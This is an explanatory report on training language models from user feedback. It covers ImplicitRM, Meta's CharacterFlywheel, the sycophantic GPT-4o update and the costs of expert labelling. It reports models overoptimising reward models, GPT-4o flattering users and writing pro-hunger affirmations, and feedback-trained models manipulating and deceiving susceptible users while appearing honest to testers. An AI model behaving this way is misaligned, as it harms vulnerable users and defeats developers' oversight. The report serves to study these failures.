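Most answers get no reaction, and a reward model that counts silence as dislike can rank a less satisfying answer higher. Suppose a programming question has two possible answers. A clear explanation satisfies 80% of users, and 30% of those copy part of it. A ready-made script satisfies 50%, and 60% of those copy it. Overall, 24% of users copy from the explanation and 30% copy the script, so a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure ranks the script first.

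The users who react are not a representative sample of all users. Suppose 2,000 users see a flattering answer that satisfies 60% of them. If 4% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 1% of the others click thumbs-down, the developer records 48 positive and 8 negative reactions, or 86% positive. Another 2,000 users see a plain answer that satisfies 75% of them, but only 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up because most take the information and leave. If 2% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer records 15 positive and 10 negative reactions, or 60% positive. The plain answer satisfies more users but receives a much lower share of positive reactions. Collecting reactions from more users would make both percentages more precise without changing their order.

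Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM to correct for silence and selection together. It starts from a simple description of a copy:

copied = satisfied × inclined to act

Each term is 0 or 1, so users fall into four groups: satisfied and inclined to act, satisfied but passive, dissatisfied but otherwise inclined to act, and dissatisfied and passive. Only users in the first group copy the answer, and the log has the same blank entry for users in the other three.

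ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate the chance p that a user is satisfied with an answer, which is the reward model, and another to estimate the chance t that the user is inclined to act. If nobody copied an answer, then

chance that the user was satisfied anyway = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For a factual question where p = 0.7 and t = 0.8, the result is 32%, so silence is strong evidence of dissatisfaction. People rarely copy anything in casual conversation, so t is much lower there. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.05, the result is 69%, and silence hardly changes the estimate. The reward model then trains on the silent factual case as 32% satisfied and 68% dissatisfied, instead of the 0% and 100% that ordinary training would use. The other network trains on the matching estimates of whether each user was inclined to act, and the procedure repeats with the updated networks.

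The method's loss provably equals, on average, the loss that a developer would compute from every user's true satisfaction, provided that the estimated shares of the four groups are right. Those shares are hard to estimate because developers can estimate only the product pt from the log. A copy rate of 20% could mean that users are satisfied 80% of the time and copy a quarter of the answers that satisfy them, or that they are satisfied 25% of the time and copy four fifths of those answers. Telling these cases apart requires another assumption or more data, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether the answer helped. The method also counts every copy as satisfaction, so a user who pastes a wrong answer into a report supplies a positive label.

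The experiments used three public datasets with known labels and simulated which users would act. The results support the claim that ImplicitRM can recover preferences when its assumptions about user behavior roughly hold, but they may not hold in real logs.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues developed 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters by repeating a procedure they call CharacterFlywheel.

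Each round starts with conversations between users and the current version. Software removes those that fail privacy or safety checks and thins out near-duplicates. It then balances the sample so that no character supplies more than 3% of it and at least 10% of it is first exchanges. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies, either in these logged conversations or while chatting with a character themselves. Bradley–Terry reward models with 70 billion parameters learn from their choices. Other models, mostly smaller, learn from users' behaviour to predict one reaction each, such as whether the user will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

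The team next builds a new version from Meta's Llama 3.1. It first trains the model by rejection sampling on recent prompts, using the best reply to each only if its score clears a threshold. It then uses DPO to correct urgent safety and style problems, and reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from the annotators' reward model. After offline checks, the team runs a week-long A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. Conversations with the new version provide data for the next round.

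The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of measuring periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at least once, so it can rise if casual users leave. The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024. Of the eight released afterwards, seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gain came from new features rather than feedback. For instance, letting characters draw pictures on request added 1.7% to breadth in version 9.

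#### Version 12

The exception was version 12, a case of overoptimisation in a live product. The reward model for user traffic scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's internal testers and contractors, scored version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far too many emojis.

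Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60%, and treat anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.4 points, 65% to 0.6 and 70.7% to 0.9. Limiting the win rate is a form of early stopping that needs no new human judgements. But the team derived the limit from one failure in eight releases, and another company's reward model might become unreliable at a lower or higher win rate.

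The reward models also went out of date quickly. On comparisons from logged conversations, a model trained on annotations up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of the test comparisons from the same batch, but on only 56% to 58% of those from the next three batches. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting, its accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch.

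#### Four biases in user signals

The team tried optimising the policy with the models of user behaviour, but concluded that these models were unsuitable for driving reinforcement learning directly. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which version was better. However, Nie and colleagues found four biases that a policy could exploit.

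Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups scores wordy answers above questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, and the model learns to reward those. This resembles the sycophancy learned from paid raters, but here it comes from when users click as well as from any liking for praise.

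The other two biases come from the conversation rather than the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions is much higher in some uses, such as romantic role-play, than in others, such as image generation, so a model can predict reactions well just by recognising the use. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier messages, since someone who has been happy for ten messages will probably react well to the eleventh. Neither shortcut helps to choose between two replies to the same message, so a model that predicts logged reactions accurately may still rank replies badly. If a reply can make any conversation look like romantic role-play, reinforcement learning could make the problem worse by rewarding such replies.

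Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used the continuation and thumbs-up models only as extra scores in rejection sampling. The team credits this restriction with keeping reward-model win rates below 70%.

#### Fresh prompts

Reinforcement learning in this system improves only the last reply in a fixed conversation. If the earlier replies came from an old version of the policy, the policy trains on conversations it would no longer have. The team trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher among users of the first policy, a large effect given that the reward model was unchanged.

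A policy can also learn unwanted behavior from its prompts. To stop the policy from using more and more emojis, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to the policy imitating earlier replies in the prompt. They now clean the prompts as well.

### Engagement and benefit

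Nie and colleagues aimed to raise engagement, but some other measures also improved. In chats with mildly uncooperative testers, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals to real users dropped from over 20% to under 5%. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. The researchers reported no measure of whether users benefited from the time they spent.

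Engagement is an unreliable measure of benefit to the user. A person who asks a character for help with insomnia may get good advice, close the app and sleep. A reply that hints at a secret may keep the same person typing until two in the morning, and a week-long test would count the second reply as the success. People may also return to a character because its company does them good, and the test would count that the same way.

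With ordinary assistants, a further message often means that the answer fell short. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined about 100 conversations from two public collections and marked every user message that contained feedback on the previous answer. In WildChat, where people mostly used a chatbot for daily tasks, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, where people mostly tested chatbots, 43 of 74 did. Praise was rare in both. A reward model that counts each further message as a success would therefore reward many answers that users were trying to correct. Meta's characters serve a different purpose, so these proportions may not apply to them.

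Measuring whether a response helped the user requires information from outside the conversation or after it, such as whether the code ran, whether the user returned the product, or what the user thinks of the advice a month later. This evidence takes longer to collect than clicks and is scarcer, and even a user's later opinion can be wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

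OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI says that it ordinarily uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to help teach its models, and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases,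 but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Shifting weight between two reward signals can change a policy's behaviour even when neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.24 points lower than the frank one's, but with weights of 60% and 40% it is 0.02 points higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights in either account.

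Outsiders drew firmer conclusions. According to *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had used thumbs data as an additional reward for the first time, and he called any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI did say that the update introduced the extra signal, but it didn't explain how earlier models had learned from thumbs data, a practice its first account described as normal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames lapses in quality control. Measuring how much the thumbs signal contributed would require training the same update without it, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

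The episode is clearer evidence about testing. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will pass a test based on their reactions. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add a sycophancy evaluation and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

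### Users who are easier to influence

The flattery in GPT-4o was easy to notice because so many people saw it. Training on user feedback can also produce behaviour that varies between users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams and colleagues, describes models that learned from this training to treat susceptible users differently from others.

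This can happen because the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the user has revealed in the conversation. Suppose 5% of users reward a manipulative answer with 2 points more than an honest one, and the other 95% give it 2 points less. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, the manipulative answer scores 1.8 points lower on average, and training suppresses it. If the conversation reveals which group the user is in, the reward model can learn a separate score for each group.

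With β = 0.5 and both answers equally likely at the start, the optimal policy manipulates the susceptible users 98% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time. This produces higher average feedback than treating everyone alike would. Testers who don't resemble the susceptible users would see a nearly honest model. Averages over all users are therefore a poor safeguard, and a developer needs tests that imitate people who are lonely, credulous or in distress. Those tests need to score the model's answers by something other than the user's own reaction.

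### What users notice and models miss

Despite these failures, users know things that raters and AI judges cannot, such as what they meant by a question and whether the advice worked. Their written corrections are the richest source of this knowledge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much these corrections help a language model revise a faulty answer.

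Researchers extracted complaints from real chats and kept the 48% that a language model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. This filter excludes complaints about one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model then revised each of 1,000 answers twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, including the complaint raised the rate from 26% to 53%.

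These figures are rough because an AI judge decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts on real chats agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test also favors revisions written in response to a complaint, since it measures whether they addressed that complaint.

A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers planted the errors themselves. For example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it deleted all accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. In this experiment, the judge's verdicts matched the human check well (kappa 0.81).

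Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the feedback, to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. With planted errors, it chose the fixed version 81% of the time when Qwen had written the revisions, but only 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. In real chats, it did so 54% and 34% of the time, respectively, though some of its apparent mistakes may be cases where the revisions were misclassified as fixed or not fixed.

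A model may be worse at noticing errors that it can't correct without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected one 88% of the time for errors it could have fixed unaided, and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. An AI judge that replaces human raters may therefore miss some of the errors where human feedback is most useful.

#### Mixed results from chat logs

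Turning corrections into training data has worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that training a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they criticised can make it worse. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules, and users praised it for complying. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average, so the value of praise depends on who is using the product and for what.

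Finding the feedback is also difficult. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations for it, using a prompt they had improved. The model found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

The team then had a stronger language model rewrite the criticised answers, taking the complaints into account, and trained a smaller model to imitate the new answers. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

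Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that biased evaluation has hidden the value of feedback in studies like this one. One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons on LMSYS fits that explanation. A strong model answered each question twice, once using the user's complaint and once from the original question alone. A reward model preferred the answer based on the complaint in only 19% of cases when the complaint was left out of its input, and in 48% when it was included. Judges that lack the feedback are clearly biased against answers that use it, but even with the complaint included, those answers had no advantage. A good model may already avoid the older chatbot's mistake when given only the original question, in which case the complaint adds little.

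### Learning on the job

Errors in reading feedback matter more when a model learns from it repeatedly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with small language models that handled 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In the main experiments, a model with 600 million parameters bought products in a simulated online shop, and simulated users reacted in words. The table gives the model's average scores out of 100 on shopping tasks held back from training, where it started at about 13.

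| Who chose the training examples | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27 | Not measured |
| The model itself, told what the user said | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate network asking how satisfied the user was | 23 | Not measured |
| A separate network asking first whether the user gave a clear verdict | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

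The first separate network averaged 23 over five runs, but two runs reached 55 and 57, and the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In those three, the network scored polite goodbyes as approval. One user whose assistant had bought nothing thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the network gave this the highest possible score. The model trained on the failed attempt and soon stopped completing purchases.

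Kongsilp then changed the network to check whether a reaction judged the result before scoring it. In a test on recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as success, down from 15.8%. On day 14, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, and the fifth had collapsed after one misread goodbye. The improved network was designed to avoid that kind of failure, and its labelling guide contained an almost identical example, so the test was easy.

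The four good runs later fell to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Kongsilp does not know why. The cause may have been too few examples, since these runs had only about two a day, compared with 20 or more in the runs judged by the true outcome. But some earlier runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Nobody tested this explanation with a run that had accurate judgements at the same low rate.

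Among 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training examples usually ended with lower scores. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that relied on a separate network, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. However, in successful runs the model mostly learned the simple skill of finishing a purchase, and hardly got better at choosing the right product.

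Kongsilp's last experiment used a customer-service test in which the simulated customers could not see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had made wrongly or not at all. The network classified their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. When the model was trained only on real successes, its score still fell to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, while the losses were in retail and telephone support. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and balancing the examples across the skills the model needs to keep.

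## What feedback costs, and how commercial deployment changes its supply

The wage bill for a set of human judgements is the product of four numbers:

wages = items × raters per item × hours per judgement × hourly wage

Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons of everyday chatbot answers. If one contractor judges each pair, takes five minutes and earns $20 an hour, each comparison costs $1.67 and the whole set about $83,000. If the answers are legal memos or treatment plans, the rater may have to be a lawyer or a doctor who takes twenty minutes and earns $100 an hour. Each comparison then costs about $33, and the whole set about $1.7 million.

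Both wages are realistic for 2026. The Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, gives pay of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. The figures come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train AI systems.

The time per comparison varies even more than the wage. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds for a pair of video clips, so at $20 an hour the 900 comparisons used to train the backflip would cost about $20. At the same wage and five minutes each, the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic used for Constitutional AI would cost $225,000, and the 1.4 million that Meta reported for its Llama 2 models in 2023 would cost $2.4 million. These totals are estimates from the formula, not figures from the companies' accounts.

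Having three raters judge every item would raise the two bills for 50,000 items to $250,000 and $5 million. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on single labels did about as well as one trained on unanimous labels, at least for engagement. With one rater per training item, adding a separate test set of 2,000 items with three raters each would increase either bill by only 12%.

A developer who hires through a company like Mercor also pays the company's markup on wages. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report on the company's finances. At that rate, the customer pays about $1.50 for every dollar of wages. Some labels are also useless, and if the developer discards a fifth of them, 50,000 usable comparisons cost about $156,000 in the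 cheap case and $3.1 million in the expert one.

Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. If the vendor takes the same share, that would buy 200,000 of the cheap comparisons or 10,000 of the expert ones, before any are discarded. He expects the developer to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hopes the model will visibly improve by week four or five.

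Timing adds to the waste because the comparisons should be on-policy, meaning between outputs of the model being trained. Vendors book workers weeks ahead, so a developer whose training runs late can't easily postpone the order and may pay for judgements of outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that contributed nothing to their final models.

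### Buying fewer labels, or cheaper ones

A comparison gives a reward model little information if its result was nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one judgement gives about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so one label on the first pair gives about as much information as five on the second.

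Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a better guide to which pairs of answers to label than how close one model's prediction is to 50%. A single model may predict an even split because it had too little training data on similar answers, or because it has correctly learned that raters disagree about them, and more labels help only in the first case. Several models trained on ample data should all predict the same even split, whereas models that lack data should differ.

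In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues used simulated raters and chose pairs according to the reward model's uncertainty. They reached a given quality with far fewer queries than by collecting comparisons passively. Christiano and colleagues, as well as Ye and Benton, used other selection methods and sometimes did no better than random choice. Simulated raters may also fail to reproduce the mistakes people make on close pairs, which are often the ones the reward model is uncertain about.

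The saving from collecting fewer comparisons depends on the price of a label. Halving the number of comparisons saves $830,000 in the expert case but only $42,000 in the cheap case, which may not cover the cost of the engineering work.

AI labels cut the price much further. Suppose a language model reads 2,000 tokens to compare two answers and writes 400 tokens of reasoning, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Each comparison costs 1.2 cents, so 50,000 cost $600, less than a hundredth of the bill for cheap human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), estimated more conservatively that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In their summarization experiment, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the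 time. The difference could be due to chance.

That result concerns short summaries, which a language model can judge about as well as a crowd worker. It is weak evidence about legal memos, where AI labels would save the most money. A developer could buy 50,000 AI labels and have experts check a random 2,500 of them for about $83,000. If the experts disagreed with 15% of the labels they checked, the disagreement rate for all 50,000 would probably be within 1.4 percentage points of that. The developer could also look for a pattern in the disagreements, such as a preference for flattering answers, before training on the rest.

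Expert judgements can also be used to train the AI judge, as in Ye and Benton's experiments. If human experts had supplied the judgements at $33 each, using the fine-tuned judge for research plans would have cut the cost from about $3.3 million to $330,000.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project that combined human and AI work. People verified a small set of comparisons using outside tools, language models used the verified examples to label many more, and reward models then filtered the rest automatically. The team assembled 40 million comparisons and trained on about 26 million. At $1.67 each, human labels for those 26 million would have cost about $43 million. The resulting reward models, with at most 8 billion parameters, led seven public benchmarks when they appeared. Based on its tests, the team attributed the improvement to the curation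 as well as the amount of data. But these benchmarks, like others with fixed answers, don't test resistance to overoptimisation.

### The market for expert work in 2026

Thousands of people hired to write example answers and grade replies helped make ChatGPT fluent. Josh Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a magazine article based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that by about the end of 2024 the industry had begun to worry that this training made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work in fields that have no such check.

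Much of this work is writing rubrics. In one project Dzieza describes, hundreds of people wrote prompts, each with an ideal answer and a rubric. Each task took several hours. On other projects, people review rubrics or write out every step of their reasoning for a model to imitate. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* follows Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions as a patient or doctor would, and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

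A rubric that takes five hours to write at $100 an hour costs $500, as much as 15 expert comparisons. The $1.7 million that buys 50,000 comparisons would buy only about 3,300 rubrics. But a rubric can be used to score any number of answers to its prompt, including answers from later policies, while a comparison covers only two. A rubric stops being useful for training once the policy reliably meets all its criteria, so customers often ask for prompts that the current model fails, which workers call stumpers.

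Problems that stump models become more expensive as the models improve. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and sees an answer half an hour later. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a pseudonymous model trainer called circe, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for the platform Outlier and earned nothing when the model solved one quickly.

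In projects that Mercor calls world-building, teams of bankers, lawyers or consultants act out the work of an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. One such company was a mining firm that had to decide whether to enter the data-centre business. Other workers then give a model tasks inside the simulated company and write rubrics for the results. Mercor also bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of business software for AI agents to practise in. Zhidongxi reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace part of human feedback.

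#### Who pays, and how much

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind products such as ChatGPT. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, announced that investors had put $750 million into the company in November at a valuation of $20 billion. He wants to sell the same evaluations and training to ordinary businesses. PitchBook, which tracks private companies, told Gold in February that the whole industry was worth at least $17 billion.

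Most of the more than five million experts in Mercor's network are presumably registered but idle, although Foody writes of them "getting paid". Dagens PS reports payments of just over $4 million a day, which would be about 80 cents a day for each expert, and Dzieza reports that around 30,000 people work in a typical week.

Pay varies enormously by type of work. The table includes rates from two more news reports, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

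| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer, whole industry | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Tagging Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
| Mathematics problems | $50 advertised, $25 for reviewing | circe |
| Describing and rating videos | Up to $45 | Mint |
| Poetry | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Law | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Medicine | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights law, highest advertised rate | $400 | PYMNTS |

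Advertised rates overstate earnings. Half of the tasks circe's friend received were reviews at $25, so his average rate was about $37.50. If a quarter of his hours were unpaid because the model solved his problems too easily, he earned about $28.

Foody has said that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, but many workers report a shortage of tasks. One contractor interviewed by bianet, a Turkish news site, went from twenty paid hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks, after the project's workforce tripled. Both accounts can be true if laboratories compete for a few specialists while thousands of generalists compete for the remaining tasks.

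#### What pressure does to the labels

Time per task is the easiest number in the wage formula for a vendor to cut. Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that deadlines had shortened and pay had fallen as projects went on. One retail expert's target for writing a prompt that chatbots could not answer fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off her time-tracking software, asked two chatbots to help her write the prompt, and had another make the result sound human, although the customer was paying for human expertise. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

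Others worked unpaid hours with the tracking software off to keep their places. The vendor's records therefore understate how long a task takes, and the next time target is likely to be too short as well.

High turnover probably also lowers quality, since new raters have to learn the instructions. In an account excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says she lost her place on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. In April, according to bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified workers and left waiting time unpaid, among other claims.

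People with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters, so these accounts don't show how common such conditions are. Dagens PS also quotes a doctor whose hourly pay at Mercor matches his medical salary. Nobody outside the laboratories can measure how these conditions affect the labels, partly because contractors sign strict confidentiality agreements (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026).

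### Whose conversations become training data

Users' reactions cost nothing in wages, but whether a company may train on a conversation depends mainly on the kind of account.

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, unless the user opts out, according to its help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* By default, it does not train on data from its business and education plans or from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Organisations that use the API can choose to share feedback, test data or ordinary traffic, which OpenAI may then use in training, according to another of its help pages.

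Anthropic also separates the two groups. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps new or resumed conversations for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not. It also keeps users' feedback on Claude's answers for five years. The changes in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, in force since July 2026, apply only to individual accounts. Businesses and developers have separate commercial terms.

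The logs available for training therefore contain too little professional work. Suppose people have nine million private conversations with an assistant, 2% of them about contracts, and companies have one million, 30% of them about contracts. Contracts then account for 4.8% of all use. If 80% of the private conversations and none of the business ones are available for training, contracts make up only 2% of the training log. More seriously, the log lacks the 300,000 business conversations about contracts, which are probably longer and harder than the private ones, and mistakes in them probably do more harm.

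These gaps help explain the demand for experts. Foody writes that laboratories want models that do economically valuable work, and that the best place to observe such work is inside companies. A laboratory that can't train on a bank's real documents can pay bankers to invent some. The invented documents come with rubrics, which real logs lack, but they contain only the problems the bankers thought of.

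Opt-outs may distort the log further. People who discuss their health or their employer's secrets have more reason to opt out than people who ask for recipes. A reward model trained on the remaining data will therefore learn from few judgements on the subjects where users are most careful.

### Data that outsiders can use

Laboratories normally keep their logs and purchased comparisons inside the company, partly for privacy and partly because of contracts. According to Lambert, vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to release the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model for which all the human preference data and the methods used to collect it have been released. The largest recent public sets of human comparisons for training models come from NVIDIA. One of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 40,000 comparisons, fewer than in the cheap example above.

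Outside researchers have two other main sources. One is WildChat (2024), which Zhao, Ren and colleagues built by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. It contains a million conversations, mostly without explicit ratings. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers, so its users were not typical of the public.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects explicit comparisons. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site ranks models by these votes and has published some of the votes. It also gives model developers data on their own models, which caused a dispute in 2025.

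Singh, Nan and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Some companies could also test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was.

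To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, when the mixture had no Arena data, and 49.9% when the share was 70%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve with the extra data, so the gain was at least partly specific to the prompts and preferences in the Arena data. An AI judge decided the ArenaHard comparisons, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

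Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures, including its count of open models. They argued that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that it was not unfair if one company chose to submit more than others. This argument is a better reply to the charge of favouritism than to the concern about data, because even under equal rules a company that tests more models receives more prompts and votes, and larger companies have more models to test.

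Expertise can also spread through vendors that serve competing customers, because a laboratory may get workers who gained their skills on a rival's project. Mercor has told investors that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It now plans to open an office in Asia to win customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. University researchers benefit less, since vendors give priority to customers that have large budgets or are well known, as Lambert notes.

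### What a company has reason to measure

A company whose assistant has 10 million subscribers at $20 a month gains $200,000 a month if it keeps an extra 0.1% of them. That would pay for 6,000 expert comparisons a month. A product team can measure the gain in an A/B test with data it already has. It would be much harder to estimate the dollar value of the assistant correcting users' false beliefs.

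This can affect the reward model without anyone intending harm. A company collects the signals its product teams already use, such as return visits and thumbs-ups, which cost almost nothing per label. A signal for honesty costs $33 an item if it takes an expert. With a fixed budget, the cheap signals will make up most of a team's data unless somebody deliberately gives them less weight. These signals also have the biases towards flattery and pleasant goodbyes that Meta and OpenAI encountered.

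Business customers create an incentive for accuracy. A law firm that pays for contract reviews loses money when the assistant flatters its lawyers and misses a clause. The firm can test several models on its own documents, the kind of evaluation Mercor hopes to sell, and switch suppliers. The incentive to favour retention should therefore be strongest in companion apps and free consumer products, and weaker where the buyer checks the work. However, under the terms described above, OpenAI doesn't train on business traffic by default, so the users with the most reason to reward accuracy supply few of the labels.

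### Deployment and alignment research

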